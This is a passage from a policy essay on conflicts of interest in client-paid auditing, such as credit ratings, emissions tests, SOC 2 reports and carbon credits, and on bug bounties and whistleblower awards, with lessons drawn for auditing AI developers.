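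Charging investors does not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants slanted their ratings towards the paying investor's position. They did so less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### A third rating agency

Politicians and regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch, a much smaller agency than S&P and Moody's, issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. To test the effect of competition, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, looked at how the two larger agencies behaved where Fitch had grown most.

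Fitch's competitors gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better. The ratings also predicted default less well. Where Fitch had a small share, companies with a "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a better rating, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

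Fitch did not choose its industries at random, but Becker and Milbourn argue that it did not simply do best where defaults were already hard to predict, because ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where it grew. They think the most likely explanations for the worse ratings are that S&P and Moody's had less future profit to protect, or that issuers had begun to shop for ratings. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different correction for where Fitch grew and found no effect on ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition makes ratings worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that issuers'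 fees raise them.

### One agency, two opinions

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 produced a comparison within a single credit rating agency, involving collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans and bonds divided into slices. Investors in the safest slices get their money first, and agencies rated most of those slices AAA.

At one of the two leading credit rating agencies, the staff who rated a new CDO also had to keep up good relations with the investment bank selling it. A separate surveillance department, which did not bring in business, rechecked the CDO some months later with the same risk model. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two departments' inputs to the model for 355 CDOs that both had examined within six months.

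The surveillance staff judged the underlying assets worse than the ratings staff had in 37 per cent of CDOs and better in only 10 per cent. Their estimates of the correlation between the assets, a measure of how likely they are to fail together, were also 15 per cent higher on average. By their figures, about one CDO in five had a AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that rating. Investors had not demanded a higher return on the CDOs where the two groups differed most, so they were probably unaware of the problem.

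The surveillance staff were more accurate, since the CDOs on which the departments disagreed most were more likely to lose their AAA rating later. Griffin and Tang also found the gap among CDOs that were nearly complete at the first rating and among those issued before 2007, so changes in the CDOs' contents between the two reports and the collapse of the mortgage market probably do not fully explain it. They could not observe motives, and the second department may simply have learned from looking later. Still, the agency had the better estimates within months and seems not to have acted on them, which suggests that a backcheck does little good if the firm whose rating it contradicts can ignore it.

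*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that CDO slices rated AAA by two agencies were more likely to default than slices with a single AAA rating. This suggests that the agencies were relaxing their standards to match each other. Banks could also have ended up with overrated CDOs by shopping among honest agencies, but then the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because the seller of a slice with only one may have hidden a worse opinion. If AI auditors relaxed their standards to match each other, requiring developers to publish every audit would not be enough.

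### Emissions tests at the corner garage

In New York State, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage of their choice. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on it. The test earns them little, but a loyal customer may spend thousands of dollars a year on service and repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. Since 7 per cent of cars fail, each extra competitor would turn about one failure in 80 into a pass. New stations,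 which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

Nobody retested the cars, so the researchers inferred cheating from patterns in the results. Some stations, such as those run by city governments and utilities, test only their own organisation's vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom change garages.

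Third, competition raised pass rates most for the cars that were easiest to pass fraudulently by erasing their stored fault codes. Erasing the codes just before the test hides a fault, but some of the car's sensors then show as "not ready" until someone has driven it for a while. The state let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two such sensors and newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to pass this way.

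Competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage with no nearby competitor has a reason to please a customer who might drive a few miles further next year. Official checks did not stop the cheating. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, with at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

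New AI auditing firms may be in the same position as the new garages. A government that wants more auditors will have to license new firms, and a firm with only two clients has a strong reason not to upset either of them.

### Seals of trust

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organisations that vouched for the sites' privacy practices. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to detailed privacy regulation. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

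*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested what the seals were worth using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their mailing lists and installed their programs. SiteAdvisor gave bad marks to sites that sent floods of email or installed unwanted software. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent without one. The difference was smaller but still significant among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

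Adverse selection would produce this pattern. If a seal is easy to get, a dubious company gains much more from it than a company that everyone already trusts. The first sites to join TRUSTe were reputable, and Edelman found that the share of untrustworthy members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4 per cent in early 2006, though he had to assume that each site's past conduct matched its present conduct. TRUSTe reported revoking only two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

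Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's rules did not cover most of what SiteAdvisor tested. TRUSTe objected to an early version of the study on similar grounds, writing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. It also said that two of the four members Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme. The objection weakens the claim that TRUSTe broke its own promises. But in testing, one certified site's sign-up form led to 485 emails a week, which a visitor who saw the seal would probably not have expected.

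A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it investigated applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 members in the sample, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. So a certifier can be paid by its clients and still be fairly strict. But BBBOnLine attracted few customers. Applicants faced a slow process and a backlog, and the programme eventually closed to new members.

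### Security reports and the Delve allegations

Businesses that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security controls. The seller chooses and pays the accounting firm. Many sellers, including AI companies, now use software to gather evidence for the audit. Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sold this kind of software and also introduced customers to auditors.

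In March 2026, an anonymous writer whose employer was a Delve customer accused the company of faking the audit process. The post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), alleges that the software supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before anyone had examined the evidence. It also alleges that more than 99 per cent of recent customers went to one of two audit firms, which signed whatever they received. A leaked spreadsheet had contained links to draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by Captain Compliance, another compliance business, says that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found test results filled in before customers had described their systems.

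Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it issued no reports, that independent licensed auditors tested the controls and reached their own conclusions, and that customers could choose an auditor from outside its network. It described the ready-made documents as templates for customers to correct, and said that reports look alike because they follow the same standards.

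A second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, dated 4 April, was more apologetic. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown too quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He said it had dropped some audit firms, stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered every active customer a free new audit. He also said the evidence pointed to a cyberattack, not a whistleblower, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

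The central allegation remains disputed. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats it as unproven but warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable. By Delve's own account, however, it recruited the network of auditors, and its software gave customers a draft of the report before the auditors tested anything. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one such company has a strong reason to keep that company happy, even though someone else pays the auditor's fees.

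Delve's reported price also seems too low to have covered the audits. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour test of the customer's defences against hackers. If that is accurate, spending the full $6,000 on the test would have paid for it at $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits. Gujarat's plants likewise paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements.

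The customer shared some of the blame. DeepDelver admits that the company knew its security policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It wanted a document that would satisfy its own customers. An AI developer that needs an audit only to close a sale or meet a legal requirement may want much the same thing.

### Carbon credits

The carbon credit market has had auditors for many years without becoming reliable. The developer of a forest or cookstove project can sell one credit for each tonne of emissions that the project prevents. The developer first chooses and pays an outside auditor to confirm the number of tonnes. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Benedict Probst and colleagues combined studies covering 2,346 projects and nearly a billion credits, and estimated that less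 than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions.

In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese argue that more auditing of this kind will not fix the problem, because auditors rely on income from the people whose projects they approve. Buyers have little reason to complain, because a worthless credit is as useful as a sound one to a company that wants to call itself carbon neutral, and it usually costs less.

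The figures do not show how much of the failure is the auditors' fault. The carbon market has no good comparison group of projects whose auditors were chosen by someone other than the developer, and the crediting programmes' rules may share the blame. A credit depends on a guess about what would have happened without the project, such as how many trees a landowner would have cut down. The rules often allow generous guesses, and an honest auditor who applies them correctly will then approve too many credits. Similarly, if an AI auditor has to certify that a developer met its own safety standard, the answer may be honest but no use to outsiders.

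### The case for letting clients pay

Financial auditing is the strongest argument for having the audited party pay. Companies have paid for audits of their own accounts for more than a century, and investors still rely on them. One explanation is that auditors lose clients when their reputation is damaged. When Japan's financial regulator suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama in 2006 over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo, about a quarter of the firm's clients left, according to Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan's *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012). Auditors in Japan had little to fear from lawsuits, so the clients probably left because of the damage to the firm's reputation.

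Having a reputation to protect did not save the audit firm Arthur Andersen. The energy company Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. Linda DeAngelo's reasoning about the value of other clients implies that Andersen should have given up Enron rather than risk losing the rest. But the partners in charge of the Enron audit probably depended on that client far more than the firm did, because their careers were tied to it. A large AI auditing firm could have the same problem if it judges its staff by the clients they keep.

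In the United States, investors can also sue. Ernst & Young agreed in 1999 to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, a company it had audited. It is less clear whether the threat of personal ruin improves audits. In *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (2012), Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no sign that audits got worse after British audit firms changed their legal form to protect partners' personal assets.

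Repeat business can help an audit, because an auditor that knows a company well has a better idea of where to look, but it also gives the auditor more to lose by objecting. Lennox found in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that British companies got more favourable audit opinions by choosing whether to keep or replace their auditors.

US law now limits that kind of shopping. A listed company still pays its auditor, but since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, not the managers, has had to hire the auditor. If the company changes auditors, it must announce the change within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor, which must say publicly whether it accepts the company's account.

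### Inspecting the auditors

The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and gets its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors review the working papers from some of a firm's audits. They visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. This resembles a backcheck, although the inspectors usually review the auditor's evidence rather than gathering their own.

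Several studies suggest that inspecting auditors improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because governments such as China's refused access. Companies whose auditors were open to inspection got more warnings that they might fail and more reports of weak financial controls. Their managers also seemed to manipulate profits less. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but a second study also suggests that inspections help. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

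Inspection also seems to have reversed some of the adverse selection. Mark DeFond and Lennox reported in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the reforms, and that these firms were worse on average than those that stayed. In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017), Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 per cent in market share after the board published its inspection reports on them, apparently because some clients wanted an inspected auditor.

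Many audits are still poor. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 per cent the year before. Those figures overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, and a badly supported opinion may still be correct. Auditors have also cheated the inspectors. KPMG recruited former board employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, so that its staff could revise the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

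The board has lost some of its political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already supervises it, but the Senate dropped that provision. The SEC's chairman then asked the head of the board to resign, and the SEC approved a smaller budget for 2026. An inspector of AI auditors would face similar pressure, particularly in its early years.

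### What the better markets have in common

The audited party pays in nearly all of these markets, so who pays cannot alone explain why some work better than others. Three other conditions seem to matter.

| Market | Who is harmed by a false report | How errors come to light | What happens if the client switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, who can sue | Bankruptcies, corrected accounts, inspections | The company must announce it |
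| Corporate bond ratings | Investors | Defaults, often years later | The issuer can turn to another agency |
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Undercover checks | Nobody notices |
| Website seals | Visitors to the site | Complaints, outside testing | Nobody notices |
| SOC 2 reports | The client's customers | Security breaches, leaks | Customers may not notice |
| Carbon credits | The public | Academic studies, years later | Buyers may not notice |

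The people harmed by a false report need to know about it and have some power over the auditor. Investors who lose money on false accounts have the motive and the means to find out why, but someone with asthma cannot trace an attack to a garage that passed a car that should have failed its emissions test. Product testing has worked well where insurers relied on the tester, because the insurers had to pay for fires caused by faulty products.

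Errors also have to be discovered while the auditor still has something to lose. Bond ratings meet this condition only partly. Defaults eventually expose bad ratings, but the analyst may have left by then, and a single default is weak evidence against a rating that allowed for some defaults.

The most direct evidence is on the ease of switching. New York's garages became more lenient as competitors moved closer, except with drivers who were unlikely to leave. Whether a client can change auditors without anyone asking why may matter more than how many auditors it can choose from.

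For the most serious risks, AI audits do poorly on the first two conditions. A business that buys a faulty chatbot can complain or cancel its contract, but the victims of a weapon that a model helped to build would mostly be strangers to the developer and the auditor, and they would learn of the error too late. Switching is a mixed case because there are few auditors to choose from, but a developer can often go without an outside audit. Requiring developers to announce when they drop an auditor, and letting the auditor reply, would be cheap and would not require anyone to measure whether a model is safe.

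## Records of rewards for reporting flaws: bug bounties and whistleblower awards

Bounty hunters and whistleblowers earn money only if they report bad news, unlike rating agencies and garages, which risk losing a customer by doing so. According to the security company Sophos, software companies have offered bounties since 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for flaws in an early version of its browser. The US government has shared the proceeds of fraud cases with informers since the Civil War. Both kinds of reward have brought in many true reports, but someone has to sort them from a great many false or trivial ones.

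### From submission to payment

A company that runs a bug bounty first publishes its scope, meaning the products that hunters may attack and the methods they may use. Reports outside the scope earn nothing, and breaking into a system outside it can be a crime. A hunter who finds a flaw sends a private report with steps for reproducing it. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether anyone has already reported it, and grading its severity. Many companies leave some of this work to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Usually only the first person to report a flaw earns the reward. The hunter normally has to keep the flaw secret until the company has fixed it, and under some programmes even afterwards.

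Most reports to Google lead to no bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers. The company's published table gives only maximum rewards. Its reviewers set the actual amount, paying less if the attack would be hard to carry out and more if the report is unusually good.

The company that pays a bounty also judges the claim, and a bug hunter who disagrees has little recourse. The makers of curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices, fixed a bug but refused to list it as a security flaw. In February 2026 someone asked MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the public list of known software flaws, to overrule them. MITRE took more than four months to decide that curl's makers were right.

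### What a hunter can expect to earn

Suppose that 20 equally skilled hunters search a program at the same time, and each has a probability *q* of finding a particular flaw. At least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^20. Only the first to report it earns the reward, and all 20 are equally likely to be first, so each hunter's chance of payment is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^20)/20

The table compares an easy flaw with a hard one.

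| | Easy flaw | Hard flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Search time | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance that a given hunter finds it | 50% | 2% |
| Average earnings per hour with no rivals | $100 | $10 |
| Chance of payment with 20 hunters | 5% | 1.7% |
| Average earnings per hour with 20 hunters | $10 | $8 |

Without rivals, looking for the easy flaw pays ten times as well. Competition removes most of that advantage, because on average ten hunters find the easy flaw and only one is paid. The company gets 100 hours of searching for $1,000, but must also handle nine duplicate reports.

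People looking for the hard flaw have only a 33 per cent chance of finding it in 800 hours of combined work. This is a bigger problem for them than the risk that someone else will find it first, which is small.

### Cheap for companies

The best-known cost comparison is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013). Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, as much as one or two security engineers. Each also supplied around a quarter of the flaws that the browser's makers announced fixing. SecurityWeek reported the researchers' estimate that bounties were between two and hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts.

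Companies get such good value partly because they don't pay hunters for searches that find nothing. Most hunters who earned anything from either programme received only one reward. The totals also leave out the time staff spent on bad reports, and that time has grown enormously since 2013.

Mozilla paid a fixed sum for each flaw reported in its browser, while Google usually paid less but offered a few large prizes. Google received reports of more than twice as many flaws for the same money. Bug hunters may have preferred the chance of a large prize, but the browsers also differed in how many flaws they had and how hard these were to find.

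Bug hunters' returns fall as a bounty programme ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that a hunter's chance of finding one more flaw in the same program drops quickly, and that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Companies also want as many hunters as possible, which lowers each hunter's chances. Hunters therefore do better by moving to new programmes, where nobody has yet found the easy flaws. Reports to an old programme may fall because hunters have left, even if flaws remain.

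Higher rewards seem to bring in few extra reports overall. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's data to estimate a typical elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the reward would bring in only 10 to 20 per cent more valid reports. They took this as good news for companies with small budgets, since many bug hunters also work for experience or reputation. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty services to such companies.

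The finding on price is firmer than some of the others. Sridhar's earlier Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones and could not confirm that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. The published article reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

### Larger prizes at Google

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for reporting flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

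The number of flaws found each month rose by 37 per cent, while the average payment per flaw rose by 177 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an elasticity of about 0.2, close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate. But hunters found about 20 flaws in the most sensitive systems in the six months after the change, compared with about six in the previous 18 months. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.

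The number of new hunters stayed about the same, but a few of the newcomers were unusually productive, and existing hunters shifted their attention to the better-paid targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most hunters find a flaw by chance and report it for a modest sum, while a few professionals seek out the best-paid targets, and that a larger reward mainly affects these professionals.

These results are encouraging but rest on small numbers. The elasticity for the most sensitive systems could lie anywhere between 2 and 32. The average payment is also a poor measure of price, because it rises when hunters report more valuable flaws. In two other Google programmes, it rose by 76 per cent even though Google did not change the rewards. But valuable reports did not increase significantly in those two programmes, which makes it more likely that larger rewards caused the increase where Google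 raised them.

Similarly, an AI developer could offer a large prize for a specific, serious failure, which might attract the few people able to find it. Doubling every reward would be wasteful if most of the money went on easy flaws that hunters would have reported anyway.

### Rival buyers, thieves and hush money

A hunter can also sell a flaw to a broker, who resells it to governments or others that want to use it. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, but only for a narrow range of flaws. Companies therefore compete with brokers mainly for the most dangerous findings. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of its work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, argues that price alone does not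 control this market. It recommends that defenders also pay for better tools for finding flaws, because these would use up attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently.

People who handle reports of flaws can steal them. In 2022, HackerOne discovered that one of its employees had been reading bug hunters' submissions and reporting the same flaws to the affected companies under another name, collecting several bounties. A customer exposed him after he contacted it in a threatening tone. Anyone who sorts reports of dangerous flaws, including a panel that judges AI auditors, could do something similar or sell the reports to an attacker.

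A company can misuse its bounty programme to hide a breach. In late 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the bounty programme, which normally paid at most $10,000. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and nobody told it about this one. New managers revealed the breach a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony.

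Bounty hunters need to keep a flaw secret while the company fixes it, but a developer could use the same confidentiality rules to buy the silence of someone who had found a reason to delay a launch. The payment would look like an ordinary bounty. It would be harder to hide if developers also had to send serious reports to a regulator.

### Floods of bad reports

A bug hunter who sends a careless report loses very little, but the company has to spend time disproving it. Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags modelled this problem in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), along with the usual remedies of limiting how many reports each hunter can send or excluding hunters whose reports are too often wrong. Both rules make hunters check their work, but they treat all hunters alike, even though some can check a report with much less effort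 than others. Laszka and colleagues proposed rewarding accuracy instead, so that each hunter could decide how much checking was worthwhile.

Language models made the problem much worse, because they can produce a long and convincing report in seconds. The curl project had run a bounty since April 2019, paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. By July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports described a genuine flaw. CoClaw quotes figures from the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, showing that each report typically occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. With about 20 reports for every genuine flaw, the team therefore spent 30 to 240 hours per genuine flaw. Even at $50 an hour, that work cost $1,500 to $12,000, more than the average reward.

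Stenberg tried several other remedies first, according to LWN's report on one of his talks. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept reports without paying for them.

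Other bug bounty programs also received many invalid or trivial reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of little value, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Google had warned in March of invented and trivial reports, Keverenge noted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. It said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google promised an update in early 2027.

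At curl, bad reports almost disappeared after the project stopped paying bounties. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and that 15 to 16 per cent described a confirmed flaw. The drop in bad reports suggests that the bounty had attracted people who were guessing. But AI models also improved during those months, so the reports might have got better even if curl had kept paying. Google's experience with a paid programme suggests that money was part of the cause, although the two programmes cover different software and may attract different people.

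A small deposit, refunded unless a report is plainly worthless, would make guessing expensive. It would also deter amateurs who have one good finding but don't want to send money to a stranger.

### When AI finds real flaws

Large numbers of correct reports are harder to deal with, because a company cannot responsibly ignore them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, wrote that the curl project received 18 security reports on one day in May 2026, as many as in two months two years earlier. The project refused all security reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since late October it has asked people to report less serious flaws publicly, so that others can help assess and fix them. In September Anthropic reported one of the most serious curl flaws in years, which it had found with a new scanning tool, and received no bounty.

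If an AI tool raises each of the 20 hunters' chances of finding the hard flaw from 2 to 30 per cent, the company will almost certainly learn about it. The company will receive six reports on average, instead of usually receiving none. Each hunter will earn $1,000 on average, less the cost of running the tool. But if the company can run the tool itself for $500, it has little reason to offer outsiders $20,000.

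Google paid bug hunters $17.1 million in 2025. In spring 2026, it raised its top reward for attacks on Android phones from $1 million to $1.5 million but cut its standard payments for Chrome flaws, SecurityWeek reported. It also began to favour proof that an attack works over long explanations, which AI now produces easily. TechRadar described the change as a downgrade for flaws that people can find with AI.

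OpenAI raised its top security bounty to $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Intel, which had offered up to $100,000 for a critical flaw, stopped paying for reports in September, according to *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

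Triage has also changed. HackerOne had a record third quarter in 2026, 22 per cent busier than the second, and the platform HackenProof now sorts 70 per cent of its reports without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). An AI sorter costs little per report, but people will learn to write reports that it accepts, and it may discard an unusual finding that a human would understand. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). A private scheme reduces the number of bad reports but shuts out unknown hunters.

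The bottleneck is now sometimes fixing flaws rather than finding them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund backed by software companies that had paid over $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. It had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Bounties for flaws in AI models may run into the same limit, since a developer can receive many working attacks and still not know how to prevent new ones.

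### Paying insiders

Bounty hunters can attack a company's software from outside, but they cannot see whether managers ignored a warning. Whistleblower awards pay employees who can see this to report it.

Under a programme that Congress created in 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and can stay anonymous if a lawyer reports for them. In the year to September 2024 the SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people. It received nearly 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

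The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the federal government's behalf for defrauding the government. The company may have to repay three times what it took. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the Department of Justice joins the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. According to the department, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in the year to September 2025, and settlements and judgments under the act that year exceeded $6.8 billion.

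Awards this large seem to lead more employees to expose fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in industries where they could not expect such an award.

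Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos made a better comparison in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using appeals court rulings that increased the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act in some parts of the United States but not others. After these rulings, whistleblowers in the affected areas filed more suits than those elsewhere.

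Awards may also deter misconduct, which the laboratory experiments could not establish. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the SEC's programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at companies not already exposed to whistleblower suits under state laws. They compared these companies with ones that were already exposed, for which the programme changed less.

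An award has to be large to make up for the damage that reporting often does to an employee's career. In 82 per cent of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who reported, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting an AI developer, and would receive $6 million, or 20 per cent of a $30 million penalty. Reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of an award is above one in three. That chance must be higher still if the engineer dislikes risk or has to wait years for the money.

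The SEC generally refuses whistleblower awards to outside accountants for what they learn in a legally required audit, and compliance staff usually have to wait 120 days after raising a problem internally before they can qualify for one. Auditors already have a duty to report problems, and a second payment might tempt them to leave a problem out of the audit and report it to the regulator for the award. But an AI auditor whose contract forbids it to publish may have no duty to report, so a complete ban on awards would remove one of its few reasons to do so.

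### False claims and delay

In 2014 two British financial regulators examined the American programmes and advised against copying them. They worried about malicious reports and about people letting a fraud grow to collect a larger award.

The evidence suggests that rewards do not attract many false claims. In Dey and colleagues' study, when awards were larger, the Department of Justice investigated for longer and joined a larger share of suits, and more of them ended in a settlement. This suggests that larger awards did not mainly attract opportunists, whose suits should have been weaker. A settlement does not prove fraud, though, since an innocent company may pay to avoid a trial. Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed the American record in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021) and found little sign that malicious reports were a serious problem.

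Worthless reports are common, but they burden investigators more than they harm the people accused, because an accusation earns nothing until a regulator or court has acted on it. The SEC can now permanently bar someone who files three frivolous award applications from applying again, but that person can still send tips.

Delay is a more plausible danger, since awards grow with the size of the fraud. If a fraud adds $2 million a month to the eventual penalty, an informer who receives 20 per cent of it gains $400,000 for each month of silence. The rules discourage waiting. Under the False Claims Act, only the first person to sue can normally collect, so an informer who waits risks losing the award. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and in 2015 it told a former investment firm employee that an award of more than $325,000 would have been larger if the employee had reported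 sooner.

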